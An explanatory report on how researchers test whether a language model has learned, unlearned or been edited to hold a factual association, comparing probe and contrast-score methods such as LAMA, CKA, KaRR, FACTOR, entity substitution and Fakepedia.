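# Testing whether a language model has learned or unlearned an association

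## What does it mean for a model to have learned or unlearned an association?

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Through training on very large collections of text, it learns many facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that Dante came from Florence. Researchers write such a fact as a triple, (subject, relation, object), and the link from the subject through the relation to the object is an *association*. Developers, regulators and safety researchers often need to find out whether a model has learned a particular association, whether later training has removed it, and whether a false one has replaced it. They have to use experiments because a model consists of billions of numbers and contains no list of facts to check.

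For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded on 7 April 1948, when a twenty-sixth nation ratified its constitution, so the true association is (World Health Organization, founding year, 1948). An *alternative association* keeps the subject and the relation but has a false object, such as 1949. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses this pair of years because it is practically impossible to guess between them. The year 1949 is a *plausible alternative*, a false object of the right type, because general knowledge does not rule it out as it would a founding a million years ago.

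### From probabilities to a test

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these:

$$p(w_1, \ldots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Behind each of these probabilities lies a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_t$, that the network computes from the text so far. The model multiplies this list by a matrix, adds a constant, and passes the result through the softmax function, which rescales a set of scores so that they are positive and add up to 1:

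$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b})$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the constant $\mathbf{b}$ are among the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The list $\mathbf{h}_t$ is part of the model's *activations*, which the network recomputes for every input.

To turn a triple into a test, a researcher writes a *prompt* that gives the subject and the relation but stops just before the object, such as "The World Health Organization came into being in the year". The researcher can then compare the probability the model gives to 1948 with the probabilities it gives to other years (multiplying the token probabilities if the model splits a year into more than one token), or can let the model continue the sentence and read the output. The two methods can give different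 impressions. If a model gives 1948 a probability of 30% and 1949 a probability of 28%, software that always prints the most likely token will print 1948 every time, and the output won't show that 1949 was almost as likely.

A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In an example from *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

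### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

A model's answer can come from its weights, which researchers also call its parametric memory, or from the prompt. If the prompt contains nothing about the date, a model that reliably gives 1948 must be drawing on its weights. But if "A plaque in the lobby gives the founding year as 1949" comes before the test sentence, the model may well continue with 1949, even though its weights have not changed. Text in the prompt that states or implies an alternative association is called *false context*. A model can also copy the correct date, 1948, from a prompt that mentions it, even if its weights store nothing about the date.

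This mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory, because the product people use often includes more than the model. A chatbot may run a web search or fetch passages from a database, and add the results to the prompt without showing the user. CNIL, France's data protection authority, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a person may conclude that a model contains data about them when the data came from another part of the system.

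### How associations get into a model, and out of it

A model learns most of its factual associations during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which developers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the next token in a huge body of text more probable. *Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or decline harmful requests, and it can also teach new facts.

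*Knowledge editing* changes chosen associations without retraining the model from scratch. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes this as replacing (s, r, o) with (s, r, o\*), where the old object is outdated or wrong. An editor who changed the WHO's founding year to 1949 would want the model to give 1949, even when the question is reworded, and to leave the founding dates of other organizations unchanged. Many editing methods write the new fact into particular weights, but whether facts are stored in particular weights remains controversial, as *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

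*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. The *forget set* contains the data that developers want to remove, and the *retain set* contains the data whose effects should stay. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would use the word "unlearning" only when the result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained on everything except the forget set. The retrained model is one kind of *reference model*, a comparable model that never trained on the association in question. Building one for a large language model is usually too expensive, which is much of the reason unlearning methods exist.

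One practical reason to test whether a model has learned or unlearned an association is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data corrected and erased, and CNIL considers that these rights can apply to a model as well as its training data. It recommends that developers query a generative model with carefully selected prompts to see whether it has retained data about the person making the request. In guidance for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists incomplete erasure as a separate risk and gives the example of a Jane Doe whose data nobody could trace to specific parameters of a deep neural network. In India, a Delhi High Court judgment of 29 May 2026 treats the right to be forgotten as part of the fundamental right to privacy. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that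 the judgment has left lawyers asking whether anyone can make an AI system forget a person.

Safety is another reason. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and proposed unlearning such knowledge so that a user who gets past a model's refusals still cannot extract it. Its unlearning method also lowered accuracy in neighbouring subjects such as introductory virology, which shows why testers check the retain set as well as the forget set. Other associations are false. A model may describe a living person as dead, or attribute a crime to someone who did not commit it, and whoever corrects the error will want to know whether the correction worked.

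### The LAMA probe

Systematic testing of associations in language models goes back to the LAMA ("language model analysis") probe, which researchers at Facebook and University College London introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). They took triples of subject, relation and object from existing databases and wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject and left the object blank, and the model ranked every word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens by its probability of filling the blank. The score was the share of facts for which the true word ranked first. They said a model *knows* a fact if it fills the blank correctly.

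BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, performed best. On the largest collection, 34,039 facts across 41 relations, it ranked the true word first for 32.3% of the facts, in its top ten for about 60%, and in its top hundred for about 80%. It ranked the true word first 74.5% of the time for relations with a single answer on each side, such as a country and its capital, but only 1.4% of the time for dates of birth, the nearest thing in LAMA to the WHO question.

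Petroni and colleagues compared these scores with a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation. It would score 22.0% on the large collection and 1.9% on dates of birth. BERT-large therefore did worse on birth dates than a baseline that uses no information about the person, and some of its correct answers elsewhere may depend more on the relation than on the person or place in the question. Petroni and colleagues also warned that the model might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

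They also argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different template sometimes retrieves a fact that the first one missed. Such misses do lower the score, but lucky hits raise it, so the total is not a strict lower bound. The scoring can also turn a near tie into a failure. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, with Rome listed first. The true answer is Florence, so a test that counts only the top-ranked word records a failure. Ranking has other faults, most of them due to which words the true word is ranked against, but the basic design of a triple, a blank and a probability is still in use.

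### "Knows" and "believes"

In this report, "know" and "believe" refer to how a model behaves across prompts and what its activations and weights represent, both of which a researcher can measure. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can know or believe anything in the full human sense, but testing an association does not require settling that question.

Even so, there is more than one thing to measure. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They define belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to its alternatives, which for the WHO's founding means high confidence in 1948 relative to other years. One of the stricter definitions also requires the model to believe what follows from the proposition, which LAMA doesn't test. For example, a model that believes the WHO was founded in 1948 should also put its fiftieth anniversary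 in 1998.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity, justified by how well it predicts behaviour. They gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in settings such as screening patients for kidney disease, and tested whether a single number inferred for each case could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models it could, with concordance scores between 0.8 and 0.95 (0.5 is chance, 1 a perfect ordering). Weaker models were much less predictable. This supports using the word "belief" for capable models, at least for yes-or-no questions under uncertainty, and suggests that a single prompt is a noisy measurement. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the word for representations that emerge within the model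 in response to an input, so a model could satisfy one definition and fail the other.

### Four claims about one date

With the WHO example it is possible to separate four claims that people often run together:

- The model says 1948: given a certain prompt, it outputs 1948.
- The model holds 1948: its weights carry the association, so that the date is there without help from the prompt.
- The model no longer holds 1948: it once did, and some later change to the weights has removed the association.
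- The model has not acquired 1949: its weights do not carry the alternative association.

When a model answers that the WHO was founded in 1948, that is weak evidence that it has learned the date. The prompt may have supplied the year, or the model may have correctly guessed a year from the late 1940s. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang et al., 2026) describes an edited model that gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when it had to complete a sentence, but went back to the original, "New Gods", when it had to choose between the two. A model can also fail to output a date it has learned. Developers can train it to reply "I don't know" to questions about the WHO, which may leave the date unchanged in its weights.

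For the same reason, a model that has stopped saying 1948 may still hold it. *Suppression* makes information hard to elicit, while *removal* leaves no trace of it in the weights. A filter that deletes 1948 from every answer is pure suppression because it leaves the weights unchanged, and EDPS recommends such filtering only where unlearning is not viable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, at which the information is weaker inside the model but not entirely gone. Asking the model directly is not enough to distinguish these states. Deeb and Roger formally define removal based on whether the weights would differ if the true answer had been 1949.

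How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. It suggests that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. However, a method designed to remove an association may only suppress it.

Finally, a model can lose 1948 and also learn 1949. One of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on the wrong answers to a question, written as plain statements. For the WHO question, that means training on 1949. A fall in the probability of 1948 would then not show that the model had avoided learning the false date, and might be a result of learning it. The model could also hold both years and give one or the other depending on the wording of the question.

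A model that has learned to give false answers may still contain the true ones. If a model with no information about the dates were asked a hundred questions, each offering the true year and an equally plausible false one, it would pick the true year about fifty times. A model that always picked the false year would still contain all hundred dates, because anyone who noticed the pattern could recover them by reversing its answers.

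## How do false alternatives show whether an association has been learned?

LAMA-style tests check only whether the true object ranks first. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, point out two faults with this. First, a question can have several right answers, but only one word can rank first. When a model had to name a country that borders Germany, its top three words were France, Russia and Austria. The test recorded a failure because it accepted only the Czech Republic, although France and Austria are also right. Second, a word can rank high only because it often appears near the subject in the training text. The model put "Hindu" first when it had to name the religion that Adi Shankara, an eighth-century Hindu philosopher, was affiliated with. But it also put "Hindu" first for the religion he was against, so its correct answer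 is poor evidence that it had learned which religion he belonged to.

There is no general standard for how high the probability of the true object should be, so it is hard for a tester to interpret that probability without the ranking. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, followed eight small open models through training and compared several scores that take little compute with how well the models wrote out answers to trivia questions. The probability of the correct answer on its own had an average correlation of −0.58 with written performance, so if anything it tended to fall as performance improved (on arithmetic, the correlation was 0.81). When they compared the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, the correlation on trivia was 0.87.

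A *contrast score* compares the probability a model gives to a true association with the probability it gives to false or mismatched versions. A tester can make the false version by changing the relation, changing the object, or keeping the whole claim and changing whether the preceding text labels it true or false.

### Contrastive Knowledge Assessment

Dong and colleagues change the relation. Their method, Contrastive Knowledge Assessment (CKA), takes a true triple (s, r, o) and a relation r′ that does not hold between s and o. If the model has learned the association, o should be more probable after the true prompt than after the false one:

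$$P(o \mid s, r) > P(o \mid s, r')$$

Dividing the left side by the right gives a score that is above 1 when this condition holds. Any single false prompt may be odd in some way, so they average over several. They also add a constant, α, to the top and bottom, which steadies the ratio when both probabilities are small:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(s, r, o) = \frac{P(o \mid s, r) + \alpha}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[P(o \mid s, r')\right] + \alpha}$$

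Suppose a model gives 1948 a probability of 0.02 after "The World Health Organization came into being in the year". After three prompts with false relations, such as "The World Health Organization ceased to exist in the year", it gives 1948 probabilities of 0.004, 0.005 and 0.006. These average 0.005, so with α = 0 the score is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. With α = 0.05, which is added to both numbers, the score is 0.07 / 0.055, or about 1.27. A larger α moves the score closer to 1 but never past it, because adding the same amount to two numbers leaves the larger one larger. Dong and colleagues count a fact as not correctly learned if its score is below 1, so the choice of α doesn't affect their result. It would matter at a threshold of 2, where the fact in this example would pass with α = 0 and fail with α = 0.05.

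The score addresses both faults of ranking. Other correct answers don't enter the calculation, so the Czech Republic scored 4.45 as a neighbour of Germany even though it was not among the model's top three words. Because the subject and object are the same on both sides of the ratio, a tendency for them to appear together raises both sides. "Hindu" scored only 0.98 for Adi Shankara, which counts as a failure even though the word ranked first.

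Dong and colleagues wrote three false templates for each relation and applied the method to T5, an early family of language models from Google. The share of true facts that scored below 1, which they call the *false rate*, was 48.1% for T5-base on a set of 100 facts and 51.3% on a set of 1,000. For T5-large, it was 46.2% and 45.0%, respectively. T5-large has only 770 million parameters, so these figures are outdated as a measure of what language models know, but they are still useful for judging the test.

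These false rates are close to what noise would produce. If the four probabilities for each fact differed only by accident, the true prompt would beat the average of the three false ones about half the time, or somewhat less often if a few probabilities were much larger than the rest. About half the facts passed the contrast test, yet when the models had to fill in a missing subject or object, they got only 0.6% to 2.5% exactly right. Some of those passes may reflect weak but real associations, and others are probably luck. A training experiment gives better evidence that the score responds to learning. After Dong and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the 100 facts, T5-base's false rate fell from 48.1% to 17.1%, and its exact answers rose from under 1% to 82%.

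### What a score near 1 can mean

A score near 1 may mean that the model has not learned the association or that it did not process the meaning of the false prompt. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted words such as "not" into the LAMA prompts and found that the predictions often barely changed. BERT-large gave "fly" a log probability of −0.5 after "Birds can" and −0.3 after "Birds cannot". This pair would give a contrast score below 1, so a tester might conclude that the model had not linked birds with flying, even though it completes "Birds can" correctly. The 0.98 for Adi Shankara is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may not have learned his religion, or it may have learned it but not processed the word "against".

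Current models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on negated versions of questions that the models had answered correctly. On average, the models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked which city is *not* the capital of Spain. They repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it originally. Any contrast score that uses negated prompts may therefore be least reliable for the model's strongest associations.

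However, a negation can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, and compared the probabilities of two candidate answers under each. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the candidates might be "frog" and "mammal". The models preferred the right candidate in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% with it, which is about chance. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, the negation raised the probability of the right candidate relative to the wrong one, so a model might still prefer "frog", but by a smaller margin than without the negation.

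This supports comparing probabilities across prompts, but Zhou and colleagues compare two objects under both prompts, while CKA measures only one. If a false prompt makes every year less probable, for example because a month is a more likely continuation, the CKA score for 1948 goes up even if the model has never linked that year to the WHO. Comparing 1948 with 1949 under both prompts would remove this problem. A tester can also try the same false templates on facts the model has clearly learned, such as the founding of the United Nations in 1945. If those score near 1 too, the templates are probably the cause.

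Scores well above 1 can also mislead. A model that gives 1948 a probability of 0.000004 after the true prompt and 0.000001 after the false ones scores 4, the same as in the example above, although it would almost never output 1948 in either case. Here α does help, since setting it to 0.001 lowers this score to 1.003 but lowers the earlier one only to 3.5. Reporting the two probabilities along with their ratio lets readers see the difference.

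### Changing the object

The obvious way to avoid prompts that the model may misread is to keep the prompt as it is and change the object. Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, did this with a variant of CKA:

$$\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{\mathbb{E}_{o'}\left[P(o' \mid s, r)\right]}$$

Here o′ is a false object, so for the WHO the score compares 1948 with 1949 after the same prompt. The truth ratio in TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, also compares true and false answers to the same question.

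Schott and colleagues built a set of 303,000 true statements with false counterparts in 20 languages, mostly by machine translation from about 26,000 English statements. A model passes on a statement if the ratio is above 1, so guessing would score 50%. LLaMA-33B, a model from Meta, averaged 79.3% across the languages, while mT5-xl, a multilingual relative of T5, averaged 52.5%. In English alone, the best LLaMA model scored 89.6%. LLaMA's score in a language had a correlation of 0.78 with the number of the test's subjects that appeared on an average Wikipedia page in that language. This fits the idea that the score reflects what was in a model's training data, though languages with fuller Wikipedias presumably also have more text of other kinds.

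Changing the object brings back versions of both problems that CKA was meant to fix. Some questions have several right answers, so the tester has to make sure that the "false" object isn't also true, as Poland would be if the question asked for a country that borders Germany. A common object can also get a higher probability than a rare one just because it is more common. For the sentence "Cape Monaco is a part of the continent of", LLaMA gave "Europe" a higher probability than the correct answer, "Antarctica". Schott and colleagues point to the many European people and places on the cape's Wikipedia page.

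Schott and colleagues scored only the first token after the prompt, which doesn't work when the true and false objects start with the same token. If a model splits 1948 into "19" and "48", and 1949 into "19" and "49", the ratio is exactly 1 whatever the model has learned. Tests that involve dates in particular need to use the probability of the whole object.

FACTOR, a benchmark that Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, goes further and compares whole sentences. Each item has an opening passage from a real document, the sentence that actually comes next, and three false versions of it that a language model wrote. For example, a true sentence says that a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a false version changes the year to 1987. Other false versions change a person, an action, a pronoun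 or the order of events. The tested model passes if the true sentence, $c^+$, has the highest average log probability per token of the four:

$$c^{+} = \underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

where t is the opening passage and |c| is the number of tokens in the sentence. Without the division, longer sentences would tend to lose just because they contain more tokens.

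FACTOR requires the true sentence to be more probable than every false one, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than their average. Suppose a true object has a probability of 0.02 and three false ones have 0.03, 0.001 and 0.001. The false ones average about 0.011, so the ratio of the true probability to the average is close to 2 and the model passes the test that uses the average. It fails FACTOR's test because one false object is more probable than the true one.

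With four options, guessing would score 25%. In 2023 the best models scored 58% on sentences from Wikipedia, 68% on news and 56% on answers to specialist questions. They did better on news than on Wikipedia even though Muhlgay and colleagues chose news articles from after the end of the models' training data, so the models cannot have learned what those articles newly reported. Much of the news score must come from the opening passage, from older background knowledge, or from a general sense of which sentence fits. That suits FACTOR's purpose of measuring how likely a model is to write false things, but a test of whether a model has learned one particular association would need a prompt that doesn't help with the answer.

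### Removing the relation or the subject

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, compare the true prompt with vaguer prompts instead of false ones. Their Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR) has two parts. One divides the probability of the object by its average probability when the prompt names the subject but could express any relation. The other divides it by its average probability when the prompt gives the relation but could name any subject. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

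$$\mathrm{KaRR}(s, r, o) = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

The second fraction keeps a model from scoring high just by naming the most common object for a relation, as the LAMA baseline does. For example, a model might give "English" a probability of 0.30 as the native language of someone it has no information about, and 0.25 for people in general. The second fraction is then only 1.2, so if the first fraction is 30, the score is the square root of 36, or 6. The same model might give 1948 a probability of 0.30 as the founding year of the WHO, 0.01 when the relation could be anything, and 0.005 when the organization could be any organization. The fractions are then 30 and 60, and the score is about 42.

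A fact counts as known if it scores above 22. Dong, Xu and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of facts GPT2-XL "knows" would match the share that human raters found in a sample of 200. GPT2-XL is an OpenAI model from 2019, and a threshold fitted to it may not suit other models. The threshold is also harder to reach for facts with common answers. If "English" has a probability of 0.25 for people in general, even a model that is completely certain of the answer gets only 4 for the second fraction, and it fails unless the first is above 121.

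KaRR handles differences in wording well. It sums over many names for each subject and object, and over almost six templates for each relation on average, so "playwright" and "dramatist" both count as correct for Shakespeare. On 410 facts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of GPT2-XL's knowledge, compared with 0.17 for a test that accepts only the top answer.

Dong, Xu and colleagues also checked for false positives. They took real facts and replaced each object with a false one that GPT2-XL tends to predict for that relation whoever the subject is. A good test should reject all of these. A LAMA-style test that accepts any object among the model's top ten answers accepted 64.3% of them, while KaRR accepted 1.9%. Most of that gap is due to the lenient top-ten rule, since a test that accepts only the top answer accepted 3.8%. A test that takes a plain average over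 several prompts, with its own threshold, accepted none, but it agreed less well with the human raters.

### Calling the same claim true or false

A more recent method changes neither the relation nor the object. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, put one of two introductions before a complete claim, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". They then measure how probable the claim is after each. If y is the claim, and q₁ and q₀ are the model's probabilities for it after the "true" and "false" introductions, the Contrastive Factual Evidence is

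$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y)$$

They divide this by the number of tokens in the claim and average it over five pairs of introductions. To turn the result into a probability that the claim is true, they add the log of the prior odds, which express how common true claims are in the test set, and pass the sum through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

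$$\hat{\eta}(y) = \sigma\left(\hat{E}(y) + \hat{\alpha}\right)$$

(This α is the log prior odds and has nothing to do with the constant in CKA.)

Many errors affect both terms equally, so subtracting one term from the other cancels them. Bayes' rule says that the log odds of a claim being true equal the log prior odds plus the log of a ratio, which is how often the claim would appear among true statements divided by how often it would appear among false ones. The model's q₁ and q₀ are estimates of those two frequencies. If ε₁ and ε₀ are the errors in their logarithms, the error in the log odds is ε₁ − ε₀, plus any error in the log prior odds. Suppose the claim contains a rare name, which makes the model underestimate its probability by a factor of 100 in both cases. Each logarithm is then too low by about 4.6, but their difference is unaffected.

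Srey and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting probabilities can be from the true frequencies. If the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, and the prior is right, the calibration error is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

This comes to about 0.35σ when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11σ when their correlation is 0.9. The errors are probably correlated, since the same model scores the same words both times, but we can't tell from the proof how strongly.

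The tests used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages and 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. The main comparison is with P(True), which prompts the model to say whether a statement is true or false and uses the probability of "True" as the score. A normalized version divides that by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The table gives two measures for each method. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probabilities a method assigns and the share of statements that are actually true, so lower is better.

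| Language | AUROC, contrastive | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, normalized P(True) | ECE, contrastive | ECE, P(True) | ECE, normalized P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| French | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
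| Portuguese | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Thai | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The contrast clearly beats plain P(True) on both measures. It is better calibrated than the normalized version, which is itself a kind of contrast, but no better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Subtracting helps, since the difference gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the "true" introduction alone and 0.60 for the "false" one alone.

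The calibration looks best in Hindi and Thai, where the method is worst at telling true statements from false ones. A method that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on a set that is half true and half false, but it couldn't tell them apart. Dividing the evidence by the claim's length pushes the probabilities toward 0.5. If a claim of ten tokens is 20 times as probable after the "true" introduction, the undivided evidence is the natural log of 20, or about 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. Dividing by ten reduces the evidence to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. The calibration also depends on the prior. When Srey and colleagues changed the mix of true and false statements without updating the prior to match, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4.

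Even in English, a false statement scores higher than a true one in about 22% of random pairs, so a positive score for "The WHO was founded in 1948" is weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if the same sentence with 1949 scored clearly lower. That test combines a change of introduction with a change of object. If neither comparison separates the two years, the association may still be present in the model's internal activations, which have to be tested separately.

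### Choosing the alternatives

All of these scores depend on what the tester compares the truth with. A false object should be of the same type as the true one. Hangya and colleagues give the example of which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, for which their answer is Norway. When they drew wrong answers at random from other questions, they got "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". A model can reject all three if it has learned only that the answer must be a country, but it needs to know more to choose Norway over Germany, Italy and Poland. Random wrong answers still worked for tracking a model's overall progress in training, where the results correlated with written performance almost as well as those from plausible wrong answers (0.86 against 0.87). But they would be nearly useless for deciding whether a model has learned one particular fact.

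The objects should also be about equally common, as the Cape Monaco example shows, and about equally long. Dividing by length, as FACTOR does, only partly corrects for a difference in length. In a name like "Buenos Aires", the second word is almost certain once the first has appeared, so a long name can get a high average probability per token. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) discusses the related problem that a model divides its probability among different spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". An object with several common names may look improbable if the tester counts only one of them. Neighbouring years avoid most of these problems, which is another reason to pair 1948 with 1949.

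Alternatives should be hard to reject but certainly false, and these two aims conflict. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) reports that wrong options written by GPT-4o were more obviously wrong, which made them less likely to be invalid but also made the questions easier. The year 1946 would be a tempting but bad alternative for the founding of the WHO, because countries signed the organization's constitution that year and some texts may treat the signing as the founding. Muhlgay and colleagues had people check a sample of FACTOR's false Wikipedia sentences and found that 97.6% were false but only 87.4% were self-consistent. If a true sentence says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, a version in which they divorced in 2009 is easy to reject without knowing anything about the couple.

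False relations can also raise the score when the model hasn't learned the association. For a person's native language, Dong and colleagues used the false templates "cannot speak", "have learned" and "is teaching". The average CKA score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which they regard as a large overestimate of what T5 knew. A person has one native language but may have learned or taught many, so the probability in those prompts is spread over more languages and each gets less. The score's denominator shrinks and the score rises, whether or not the model has learned anyone's native language. The templates also aren't certain to be false, since many people teach their native language.

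Differences in style can also reveal which sentence is true. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options written by different language models resemble one another but generally don't resemble those written by people. If a person wrote the true sentence and a model wrote the false ones, the tested model may pick out the true one by its style. It is safest to make all the versions the same way, for instance by putting different years into one template.

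Finally, testers should not pick alternatives because the tested model assigns them low probabilities, since that makes the model more likely to pass even if it has not learned the association. Suppose a model has not learned when an organization was founded and ranks ten possible years, including the true one, in random order. If the tester picks three of the nine false years at random, the true year will rank above all three 25% of the time. If the tester picks the three least probable false years, the true year will rank above them unless it is among the bottom three of the ten, so the model will pass 70% of the time. If the tester picks the three most probable false years, the model will pass only 10% of the time.

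FACTOR selects false alternatives better by filtering them with a separate small model, GPT-2, instead of the tested model. It rejects any false sentence whose average log probability is more than 0.2 below that of the true one, which removes alternatives that are easy to dismiss. Muhlgay and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models, so the filter was not fully separate from the tested models in that family. To compare a model before and after training, the tester should fix the alternatives in advance and use the same ones both times. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from the new alternatives instead of from what the model has learned or lost.

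## What does a model's response to a false context reveal?

Contrast scores measure which object a model prefers when the prompt favours neither. In a harder test, the tester puts the false object in the prompt and checks which answer the model gives. For example, the tester might write "The World Health Organization was founded in 1949" and then ask for the founding year. A model that still answers 1948 cannot have copied that date from the prompt, so the date is probably stored in its weights. A model that answers 1949 may still have 1948 stored, because its answer depends on how it treats prompts as well as on what it has learned.

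### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the method for systems that read a passage before answering a question. They replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name, date or number of the same type. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

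They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of altered passages after which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share after which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times, and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

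On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models also ignored the passage more often if their training passages had often lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This training taught the model to rely on the passage, but there is little reason to think it erased what the model had learned about the First World War. A low ratio can therefore reflect a habit of using the passage.

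A high ratio is also ambiguous. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so the date April 1917 still fits Germany and not Taiwan. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) points out that substitutes of the same broad type are sometimes unreasonable. Longpre and colleagues also tried deliberately absurd swaps. When they replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. It may have done so partly because the passage was odd.

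### Fakepedia

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, wrote whole false paragraphs instead of altering true ones. They began with 27,610 triples and kept the 5,327 for which GPT2-XL ranked the true object first. For each of these, they chose the four other objects from the same category (other companies, for example, if the true object was a company) to which GPT2-XL gave the lowest probability. This gave 21,308 false triples, including (iOS 8, developer, Nintendo).

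GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote a paragraph presenting each false triple as fact. In a sample of 100, human annotators judged that 79% of the paragraphs supported the false claim and not the true one. After automatic filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained, and the figure in a new sample was 97%. The remaining paragraphs make up the basic version of the dataset, Fakepedia. In a second version, the model has to combine two claims. For example, one paragraph describes the Wii U's system software as a Yahoo product, and a final sentence adds that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. Together, these imply the false claim that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano, which the text never states directly.

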